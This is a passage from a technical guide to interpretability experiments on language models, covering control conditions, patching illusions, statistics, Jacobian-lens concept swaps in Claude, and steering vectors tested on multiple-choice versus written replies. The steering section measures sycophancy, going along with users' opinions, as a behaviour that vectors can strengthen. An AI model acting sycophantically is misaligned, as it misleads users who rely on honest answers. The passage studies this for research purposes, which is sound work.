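Davide and Collovà also erased the direction used by a linear classifier that separates true from false premises with 77% accuracy. The erasure corrected no answers, which they take as evidence that information can be readable without controlling the output. But it changed only 3 of the 25 outputs, so the edit may have been too small.

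### Components as active as the ones under test

An experiment that switches off neurons or attention heads needs a control that switches off other components. If the hypothesis is about ten neurons that are strongly active on the test prompts, while most neurons in the layer are close to zero, switching off ten random neurons will change almost nothing. The chosen ten will then seem especially important only because they are active. The control neurons should come from the same layer and have similar activations and output weights, so that removing them changes the residual stream by a similar amount.

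Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, matched their controls by layer and number, but not by activity. They studied 256 neurons in the last eight layers of a pruned version of Qwen3-8B that seem to keep the model reasoning after it has already stated an answer. Their score was the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. They switched off the chosen neurons for one prediction, did the same with two random sets, and ended the reasoning early only if two conditions held:

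- The chosen neurons raised the score at least 6 points above the higher of the two random results.
- Neither random set moved the score by more than 0.75 points.

The second condition would also be useful in other tests, because it excludes prompts on which almost any disturbance changes the output. The first condition provides less convincing evidence about the chosen neurons, because they may be more active than the random ones.

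Eftekharizadeh used random sets of components, matched on layer and type, as controls. In an early experiment on 35 questions with a different kind of hint, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as the random sets. When Eftekharizadeh rescored the result over the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. So a large share recovered by a few components means little unless random components recover much less.

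### Donors from other problems

In a patching experiment, the researcher takes an activation from one run, the donor, and inserts it into another, the receiver. An activation from any other text may disturb the receiver, so the control uses a donor that differs from the receiver just as much but lacks the content being tested.

Du and colleagues applied this control to mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer is divided into many smaller networks called experts, and a router scores the experts to decide which few will process each token. The router's scores contain information about whether a step in a maths solution is correct. In eight models, a linear classifier using these scores ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 80% to 88% of the time. Du and colleagues tested whether replacing the scores changes a model's judgment of a step because the scores contain this information.

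They used 290 pairs of solutions, with one correct and one containing its first error at the step under judgment. The models' score was the log probability of "INCORRECT" minus that of "CORRECT", each averaged over the label's tokens. They then calculated two measures:

T = ½ × (change in the correct solution's score with activations from the erroneous one − change in the erroneous solution's score with activations from the correct one)

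D = score with an erroneous donor − score with a correct donor, for the same receiver

A patch that merely wipes out the model's preference makes T large, which is also a weakness of recovery scores on symmetrical prompts. If scores of −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the erroneous one both become 0, T is ½ × (2 + 2) = 2. But D is 0, because both donors leave the receiver with the same score. For D, Du and colleagues took both donors from a different problem.

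Replacing the router's scores in every layer produced a positive T in all nine models, and T was larger than for random replacements of equal length. In eight of the nine, however, donors from other problems had a larger effect than the paired donors. The final judgments showed the same pattern. Paired donors changed 6% to 23% of them, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 11% for random replacements and 7% to 35% for donors from other problems. The effect therefore did not require a solution to the same problem. Donors from other problems may have produced larger edits, so their larger effect does not mean they contained more relevant information.

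D is the relevant measure for the main question, because the outside donors in the first comparison had the same correctness label as the paired ones. D was clearly positive in only one of the nine models, GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing the router's scores changed the models' judgments, but the change rarely depended on whether the donor step was correct.

A positive control makes this result more convincing. When Du and colleagues replaced the residual stream at a single layer, D was positive in eight models, so the measure can detect an effect of correctness. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern similar to the router result when patching from the answer into the explanation. The effect was 0.194 when the donor had the original hint and 0.189 when it had a different one. Reporting only the first number would have wrongly suggested that the effect depended on the original hint.

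Models treat the invented drug name "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because of its ending. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) took activations from donor prompts with partly real drug names and patched them into prompts with entirely invented names, such as "dimiglimto". Donors with a real ending and an invented beginning greatly increased the probability of the answer that the ending implies. Donors with a real beginning and an invented ending had a much weaker effect, so sharing just any part of a real name was not enough to produce the large increase.

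### Effects through a pathway the model does not use

A patch can pass the random and donor controls and still lead researchers to a wrong account of how the model works. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and described it for patches that replace only the part of an activation along one chosen direction.

Suppose an MLP's activation includes two numbers. The first is +1 for landmarks in Rome and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but later layers add 8 times its value to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". The model computes the city elsewhere, which gives a logit difference of +4 for the Colosseum and −4 for the Louvre.

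The activation is (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (−1, 0) for the Louvre. A researcher patches from the Louvre into the Colosseum along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The Colosseum's component along this direction is 1/√2 and the Louvre's is −1/√2, so the patch moves the Colosseum's activation by −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1).

| Part of the activation patched | Activation after the patch | Logit difference, Rome − Paris |
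|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | +4 |
| First number | (−1, 0) | +4 |
| Second number | (1, 0) | +4 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | +4 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | 4 − 8 = −4 |

The diagonal patch switches the answer completely, but replacing the whole activation doesn't change it. The patch picks up the difference between the cities from the first number and changes the output through the second, although the model never connects the two. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would almost never combine them this way. Using another landmark in Rome as the donor would also have no effect, so the diagonal direction would appear to carry information about the city.

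Ignored directions are common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction of this kind in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching along it changed which name the model preferred, but patching the whole MLP had little effect.

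This suggests two checks. The researcher can patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains, or patch only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the example, that part is the second number, and patching it alone has no effect. The researcher can also test the route by holding one component fixed while swapping another.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They still credited the original paper with advancing the field.

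A whole-component patch can also fail because two parts of the component push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out, so a direction that outperforms it is not necessarily misleading. That result still calls for further evidence, such as a test on new names and templates or a comparison of the patched activation with activations from ordinary text.

This issue still matters because researchers use distributed alignment search, which looks for directions along which swapping activations changes the answer. Cho and colleagues used it to estimate that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect of correctness in the five models they tested, and Mo and colleagues used it to find directions for drug endings. The method favors directions with large effects, whatever route those effects take through the model. Eftekharizadeh also distinguishes this problem from the one donor controls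 address, because a donor control tests whether the effect depends on the donor's information, not whether it travels along the model's normal pathway.

### How many random vectors

With a set of random vectors, a researcher can calculate a p-value directly:

p = (1 + number of random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random vectors)

If the tested vector were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any rank among them. With 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048. A p-value of 0.005 requires at least 199 random vectors. In Qi and Jiang's method, a meaningless set of neurons would beat both random sets a third of the time, so the 6-point threshold matters far more than the comparison with random sets.

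The tested vector's effect should be compared with the spread of effects from individual random vectors, not just with their average. Suppose 100 random vectors have an average effect of 0 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tested vector has an effect of 3. The standard error of the random average is only 0.2, so the tested vector is 15 standard errors above that average. But it is only 1.5 standard deviations above it, and about 7% of random vectors would have an effect at least as large. Using more prompts would make the estimate of each vector's effect more precise, but more random vectors are needed to estimate how often a random vector has an effect this large.

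### How many independent prompts

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the difference between the tested and control interventions varies from prompt to prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level:

number of prompts ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / δ)²

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, detecting an average difference of 0.5 logits takes about 71 prompts, and detecting 0.25 takes about 282.

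This formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts from the same template or about the same fact tend to give similar results. With m prompts per template and a correlation of r between them, the effective number of prompts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Five templates with 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 100 / 10.5, or 9.5, independent prompts. Adding templates increases the effective number much more than adding names to the existing ones.

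Uncertainty estimates have to account for this grouping. Du and colleagues used 290 pairs from 235 problems. To compute confidence intervals, they drew 235 problems at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each problem together, and repeated this 50,000 times. Resampling the pairs separately would have treated two solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

When the outcome is right or wrong, a McNemar test uses only the prompts on which the two interventions give different results. In the Minerva experiment, erasing the false answer corrected 11 answers that the random direction did not, and the reverse never happened. If both outcomes were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. The test requires at least six differing prompts to reach 0.05.

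This p-value treats the 25 cases as independent, but some facts appear with more than one wording, so the cases cover at most 23 facts. Eight corrections against none would still give a p-value of 0.008, so a few repeats don't undermine the result. More seriously, 18 of the 25 cases used the same kind of false assumption, so the finding may not extend to other kinds.

### Choosing a layer and correcting for many tests

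Reporting the best of many layers risks the same false positives as picking the best of 144 patching sites. If an intervention has no effect at any of a model's 32 layers and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one layer appears significant at the 5% level is about 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

The simplest solution is again to test the choice on separate prompts. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer by how well its activations revealed the hint, without looking at any intervention's effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the hint direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the prompts used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test prompts, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero. Without separate test prompts, the paper could have reported the first result as its main finding.

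If there are too few prompts to divide, the researcher can run the same search on the random vectors. The researcher finds the best layer for the tested vector and for each random vector, then compares these best results, so that the search doesn't give the tested vector an advantage over the random ones.

Tests across several models, behaviours or components also need a correction for multiple comparisons. The Holm method ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one exceeds its limit. Davide and Collovà used it when they measured whether Minerva's activations separated risky prompts from safe ones in 12 categories. Four categories had p-values below 0.05, but only two remained significant after the correction, because the third-smallest p-value was 0.0177 and its limit was 0.005.

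Du and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. In their test of the router across all layers, GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of nine models with a clearly positive D, at 0.070 with an interval from 0.018 to 0.123. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.009, which is above the Holm limit of 0.0056 for the smallest of nine p-values. The exception may therefore be due to chance, which strengthens their conclusion that changes to the router rarely act through the donor's correctness.

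## One complete test, from prompts to conclusion

The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor in its answer, "8". If a model works out the answer in two steps, it should represent a spider before it answers, and replacing that representation with one of an ant should change the answer to "6". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test and many like it on Anthropic's Claude models. Their study is a good example because it combines predicted answers, control tasks and a positive control, and because other researchers have repeated parts of it on open models.

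### A direction for every token

The intervention uses the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer and position would affect the final residual stream at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 text samples to get one matrix per layer. Combining each matrix with the one that turns final activations into logits gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

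The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. For instance, a change towards "spider" also makes "8" more likely on the spider prompt, but it would not in most texts.

To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the activation's coordinates along their two directions:

new activation = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the original activation, V contains the two directions, c contains the coordinates, and σ swaps the two coordinates. If the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of the spider direction, adds 4 units of the ant direction, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Related words have overlapping directions, so the coordinates come from fitting both directions together. If the two directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, projecting the activation onto each one separately would give 5.6 and 4.0 instead of 5 and 1.

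This method needs no second prompt, so there are no tokens to align. However, the size of the edit depends on how strongly the model already represents the first concept relative to the second. If the two coordinates are equal, swapping them changes nothing. This dependence affects several of the results below.

### Fifty two-step questions

Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". General damage could have made "8" less likely, but it would rarely have made "6", the number of legs on an ant, the top answer.

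Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened on 54% of the questions for Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 67% and 56% to 81%, so the difference between Haiku and the other two models could be due to chance.

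The implied answer would rarely come first without a swap. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of models that use a recurrent memory in place of attention, checked this on 90 two-step questions. In one of its models, Mamba-1, the implied answer came first once without any intervention, 1 to 3 times with control edits of matched size, and only 5 to 10 times with the actual swaps. The high success rates on Claude therefore do not extend to every kind of model.

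Two other examples test decisions rather than facts. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" already ranked highly in the lens. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the model changed "coming" to "morning" before it reached the rhyme. This is consistent with the model planning its rhymes, but the "light" direction might also promote "morning" directly, because the words often occur together. Making the same swap in a sentence that does not have to rhyme would help distinguish these explanations.

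In the second example, the model had previously chosen option A. The prompt said the outcome had made the model happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice. The model chose A after "happy" and B after "sad". Swapping the directions for words about repeating with those for words about switching reversed both choices, so a general push towards one letter cannot explain the result.

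### Does the spider direction already contain the answer?

The "spider" direction might include a little of the "8" direction, and the "ant" direction a little of "6". The swap could then insert the new answer without the model working out how many legs an ant has. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers at different depths in the model. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. They argue that if the animal swap had worked by inserting an answer, both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

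That argument is incomplete because swaps vary in size. Suppose that, in an early layer, the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", "8" and "6". Swapping "8" and "6" does nothing, because both are zero. Swapping the animals adds 5 units of the ant direction, along with any trace of "6" in that direction. The animal swap could then take effect earlier even if it worked entirely through that trace.

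A stricter test would add a fixed amount of "6" and subtract the same amount of "8" at the layer where the animal swap works. Another would swap the two animal directions after removing any overlap they have with the answer directions. Other results make a simple leak less likely. For example, the same swap from France to China changed the capital, language and continent to the right answers for China. For a leak to explain this, the China direction would have to contain traces of all three answers, and each prompt would have to bring out the right one.

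### Swapping one part and holding the other still

Even if the lens directions can change an answer, the model may normally use information elsewhere in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each unspoken concept without the lens. For each concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and contained different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

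They split each representation into what they call its J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component is the best approximation using 25 lens directions, and it usually accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. They then tested swaps on 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Trials where the implied answer came first |
|---|---|
| Two lens directions, as before | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
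| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder works by changing the J-space in later layers. The test blocks that route by holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the untouched run, and most of the effect disappears. This is causal mediation analysis with the J-space as the intermediate step.

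The result is strong evidence that changing the remainder alone is rarely enough to produce the new answer. It does not show that the model ignores the remainder. If later layers needed both parts to indicate "ant", holding the J-space at "spider" would block the new answer even though the remainder mattered.

A related experiment made the edits equal in size. The model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and named it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another and counted how often the replacement appeared among the model's top five answers. Swapping the lens directions succeeded in 88% of trials, swapping the J-space component in 59%, and swapping the remainder in 5%. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the J-space was held fixed.

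### Where the swaps fail

A concept that is available for many purposes should work in many questions. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used 16 question templates, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. For each template, they made all 12 possible swaps between four items from its category. Only 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) made the answer implied by the swapped-in item rank first.

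These trials are far from independent. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* reports that the 192 swaps reuse 64 prompts three times each, and that the prompts share 16 templates. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the 192 trials would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 57%.

Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They also failed more often when the original concept's direction was weakly present in the activation. Part of this pattern may occur because a smaller coordinate usually means a smaller edit. The model may also process small numbers in other ways, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens directions for number words.

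Doubling the strength of the swaps raised successes to 101, but stronger edits do not always work better. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) ran the same 192 swaps on two models that pass each text through the same layers several times. Doubling the strength reduced successes from 73 to 14 in one model and from 25 to 2 in the other.

Names with several tokens cause another kind of failure, because the lens has a direction for each token but not for the whole name. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by computing directions from passages that led up to a chosen word. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" along these directions changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the names did not.

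### One passage, four tasks

The most informative controls use the same text and the same swap but change the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose language was obvious but never stated. At the question's tokens, they then swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another.

| Task | Untouched answer | Answer after swapping Spanish and French |
|---|---|---|
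| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the reported language and the answers inferred from it on essentially every trial, but it had little effect on the other two tasks. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its absence does not explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the model uses the J-space for reports and flexible reasoning but does not need it for more automatic tasks.

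The unequal answer formats weaken this contrast. Naming the language takes one word, and the swap only has to make "French" more probable than "Spanish". A French continuation would have to follow a whole passage of Spanish, so a French word may have started out too improbable for a partial effect to show. Srivastav's experiments show that steering can change the language of a reply, but they used a different kind of direction in other models. Comparing the log probabilities of matched Spanish and French words in every task would help, as would including some passages that could plausibly continue in either language.

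The question about a foreign sentence is also a weak control because "Yes" would still be correct even if the swap made the model treat Spanish as French and French as Spanish. The passage would still contain two languages. A better test would replace both languages with the same third language and include passages with no foreign sentence, for which the correct answer is "No".

The swap changed only the question tokens, so the model could still get the language from the unedited passage. The result shows that continuation doesn't depend on the language representation at the question, but continuation might still depend on the same lens direction within the passage.

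Eight passages are enough to detect a contrast this large, since eight changes against none would easily be significant on a McNemar test. But zero changes in eight passages would be compatible with a true rate of change as high as 37%, so the sample cannot establish that continuation is unaffected. More passages would narrow that range but would not correct the difference in format.

### Changing the question instead of the text

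A question can also determine whether information enters the J-space. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues placed two questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, and the other asked for that word's part of speech. Given the first question, the model correctly continued with an adjective, but words for "adjective" did not appear in the lens anywhere in the passage. Given the second question, they appeared at three positions. Because the passage was identical, only the question could account for the difference.

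They found a similar pattern with line lengths and tested its effect with a swap. The model read passages with short lines, then either continued the passage with line breaks in the right places, reported the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. The swap replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties at every position. In one example, the reported length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line breaks did not move. Results were similar across eleven passages.

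This experiment covers the whole prompt, which the language swap did not, but its null result is less informative than it looks. Number tokens were almost absent from the lens when the model simply continued the text, so the swapped coordinates were close to zero. Swapping them barely changes the activation, and the line breaks would have stayed in place whether or not the model could use those directions. The language swap avoids this problem because the name of the language was present in every task. Applying that swap to the passage as well as the question would also cover the whole prompt.

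### Removing the ten strongest directions

Targeted swaps can test only concepts the researcher has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, over three ranges of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer.

Two-step questions served as the positive control. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of them correctly without the ablation and almost none when the ablation covered the widest range of layers. The ablation affected next-token predictions in ordinary text much less. The researchers also removed random directions, but these usually account for far less of an activation than the ten most active lens directions. A later experiment on how models describe their experiences used disturbances of matched size. These left the style of the descriptions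 close to normal, while removing the lens directions made the language much more detached.

Even the widest ablation barely affected performance on five of fourteen tasks: multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, including translation, summarisation, analogies and trivia questions, the ablated model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did without ablation. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, which suggests that written steps can replace some of the information normally carried in the J-space.

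Answer format could again also explain the difference. All five robust tasks let the model choose from given options, make a simple judgment or copy part of the text, whereas the seven impaired tasks require it to produce an answer. The multiple-choice and trivia questions both depend heavily on factual knowledge, but only the trivia scores collapsed. Giving the model the same questions with and without answer options would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

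Anthropic's public summary says that the ablated model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That claim is broader than the evidence, which shows large losses on particular tasks. The summary also says that recalling simple facts does not need the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear, and that they cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not use the J-space would then be true by definition, and testing it would require an independent measure of automaticity.

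They also acknowledge that some lens readings make no sense to them and that a list of active words does not show how the concepts relate. An apparently empty reading is also hard to interpret. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens mainly captures predictions over a short horizon. Wang and Reid add that the lens cannot distinguish absent information from information that the model holds but isn't using to produce its output.

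### Outside objections and replication

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for reasoning and report. Two of the theory's developers, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they praise the language swap but question how closely the model matches the theory. Information enters the human workspace suddenly and in an all-or-none way, and their first draft noted that the paper had not shown the same for the model. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with mixtures of two country names, in which the model's middle layers settled on one country or the other.

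Dehaene and Naccache also thought the estimated capacity of 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. Further analysis suggested that the directions represent far fewer separate ideas, typically one or two per layer. Dehaene and Naccache still consider the lack of sustained recurrent activity a key difference from the brain. These objections concern whether "workspace" is the right description and do not undermine the result of the spider swap.

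Wang and Reid, of the company Fin AI, checked the swaps more directly by repeating the main experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The swap succeeded on 47 of 90 two-step questions (52%), although the untouched model answered only 57 of them correctly. In their other main result, 80 of the 192 swaps across templates succeeded (42%), close to the original 40%.

They also tested specificity by removing the direction for a concept named in the prompt, which changed 10 of 36 correct answers. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed none, but that was probably a much smaller edit. Removing ten directions gave a clearer contrast: 23 of the 36 answers stayed correct when the directions were the active ones, and 35 did when the directions belonged to random tokens.

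A narrow ablation can miss a real effect, as it did in one of their looped models. Removing one concept's direction during the second of four passes through the layers left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing ten directions in the same pass left only 6 correct. The later passes could evidently rebuild one missing direction from the model's remaining information, but could not make up for the loss of ten.

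Several other findings did not carry over to Qwen. Claude usually reported a concept that researchers had injected into its activations, but none of the concepts injected into Qwen ranked higher than 173rd among its possible answers. Line length was hardly readable from Qwen's activations even when the question asked for it. The name of a passage's language was readable only when the task required it, whereas in Claude it appeared at similar rates in all four tasks. Wang and Reid measured only whether they could read the language and the line length, not whether swapping either one changes some answers and leaves others alone. The evidence for that contrast still comes from eight passages and eleven passages in Claude.

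## Where one-token results fail to carry over to longer text

A one-token test measures an intervention's effect on one prediction, but a full reply takes hundreds of predictions, each affected by the ones before it. Researchers who have tested the same interventions in both settings find that some effects carry over and others shrink or reverse.

### The same vectors in multiple-choice questions and written replies

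Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built steering vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each vector is the usual average difference between answers that show the behaviour and answers that show its opposite. Raj chose the layer and strength using multiple-choice questions, scored by the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to its opposite. Raj kept the layer and strength fixed in all later tests.

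In the one-token tests, the vectors at their chosen settings shifted the probability on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, almost the same as the 12.5 points during selection. Random vectors of equal length and vectors fitted to shuffled labels had average effects near zero.

Raj then had the models write replies to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, with the vector subtracted, absent or added. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which condition the reply came from.

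| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's opinions, kept the expected order. Subtracting the refusal vector made the models refuse less, but adding it did not make them refuse more. Both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector increased hallucination.

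A general disturbance would explain the hallucination result, because it would do similar harm whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Raj could have tested this with the random vectors, but used them only on the multiple-choice questions. The new subject matter alone probably does not explain the failure, because the same hallucination vectors worked as intended on 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA in seven of eight combinations of model and direction.

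The ratings also leave out some of the worst replies. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three replies (4%) because at least one reply in each was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which lost 7 of its 24 refusal sets and 5 of its 24 hallucination sets. Failing to stop is an effect of steering that a choice between two letters cannot reveal. Raj also did not check the ratings against human judgments, so a small difference such as 2.62 against 2.51 deserves little weight.

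### A forced answer may not be what the model would write

A multiple-choice score compares the probabilities of the answer tokens even if the model is unlikely to write any of them. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.02 and "B" has 0.01, while most of the remaining probability is on "I", the first word of "I can't help with that". The score for "A" is its share of the two answer probabilities, or 67%. An intervention that raised "A" to 0.09 and left "B" unchanged would increase the score to 90%, but the model would still usually refuse.

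*"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option that chat models chose in their written answers. In the worst cases, the two differed on more than 60% of questions. The mismatch was especially serious in models with extensive training on conversation or safety, and it persisted when the prompt told the model to begin with an option letter. The group's follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the two differed, the written answers were more stable under changes to the question.

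Cappelletti and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:". First-token scores became more accurate and often matched the results from written answers. This makes the score easier to interpret in a causal test, but the score still measures only how the model continues an opening that someone else wrote.

These studies did not intervene on activations, but LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) compared the two formats under steering in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it yes/no questions about 80 objects, such as whether each is found in the desert. They then built a direction from the difference between the last layer's average activations for "yes" and for "no".

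At a suitable strength, steering with the direction changed the answer to "yes" for 11 or 12 of the 12 unrelated objects tested, which included a piano and a calendar. For example, the models answered that pianos are found in the desert. When the models wrote freely about unrelated objects, however, steering added words related to the concept in at most 2 of 12 cases.

LeVi and colleagues point out that the yes/no test uses the same format that produced the direction, while the other test requires the effect to spread through 128 tokens. A simpler explanation may be that the vector entered at the last layer, as Ding and Zhang's patch did, so it could only favour the same tokens at every position. The direction also comes from prompts where the model was about to say "yes" or "no", so much of it may simply favour "yes".

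One result counts against this explanation. The researchers built another direction the same way, from answers about whether a prompt was malicious, and it changed none of the 12 answers. Asking unrelated control questions would show how much of the effect is a general push towards "yes".

### Behaviours with no single deciding token

The first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal, but other behaviours have no such deciding point. A reply may be sycophantic because it never raises an objection, and a summary may be misleading even though every sentence in it is true. To study these behaviours with a one-token test, a researcher has to choose a token to stand in for the behaviour, and the result may apply only to that token.

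How easily a steering vector produces a writing trait can depend on where in the text the trait appears. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 steering vectors for traits such as formal tone, emoji use and rhyme. In both models tested, traits that affect a whole text, such as formal tone and step-by-step structure, were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the hardest.

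Rhyme may have been so difficult because a constant vector pushes equally at every token, while a rhyme needs a particular word at the end of a line. However, the hardest traits were also ones that models seldom use unless asked, which could also explain the difficulty.

A vector that works in one kind of text can also fail in another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them for emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. The scoring may explain some of this change, because a different model rated the emails and summaries on a different scale. For example, the style of a tweet ranked near the bottom on the short questions but scored much higher in the summaries.

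### Small effects can accumulate

Suppose a behaviour has a 0.1% chance of starting at each token, and that each chance is independent of the others. The probability that it appears at least once in a text of 200 tokens is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 0.18

If a behaviour has an independent 0.1% chance of appearing at each token, it appears in about 18% of 200-token texts. If an intervention doubles that chance to 0.2%, the behaviour appears in about 33% of them. An increase of 0.1 percentage points per token therefore produces an increase of about 15 points per text.

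A researcher who sampled one token per prompt would need about 23,500 prompts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.1% to 0.2%. With whole texts, about 130 per condition would be enough. Reading the exact probability avoids the sampling problem, but the researcher must know which tokens begin the behaviour, and such a small change is still easy to dismiss.

The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that only one prompt in ten can trigger the behaviour, and that the chance on those prompts is 1% per token. The average across all prompts is still 0.1% per token.

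| Average chance per token | Texts affected, same chance on every prompt | Texts affected, one prompt in ten at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.2% | 33.0% | 9.8% |

In the second case, most of the texts at risk already contain the behaviour before the intervention, so doubling the chance makes little difference. The same one-token result can therefore correspond to a 15-point or a 1-point increase in affected texts.

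Raj's data may include a real example. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the models had to write out solutions to maths problems, the same settings reduced accuracy by an average of 10.2 points, although with only 64 problems, just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear loss individually. Small disturbances could add up over a written solution, because each step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. But maths may also be more easily disrupted than the subjects in the other benchmarks. Testing the same problems in multiple-choice form would help to separate these explanations.

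### Models can correct themselves

A model can also recover from an intervention after its first few words. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering the models towards something unrelated. At every token the model wrote, they added one direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

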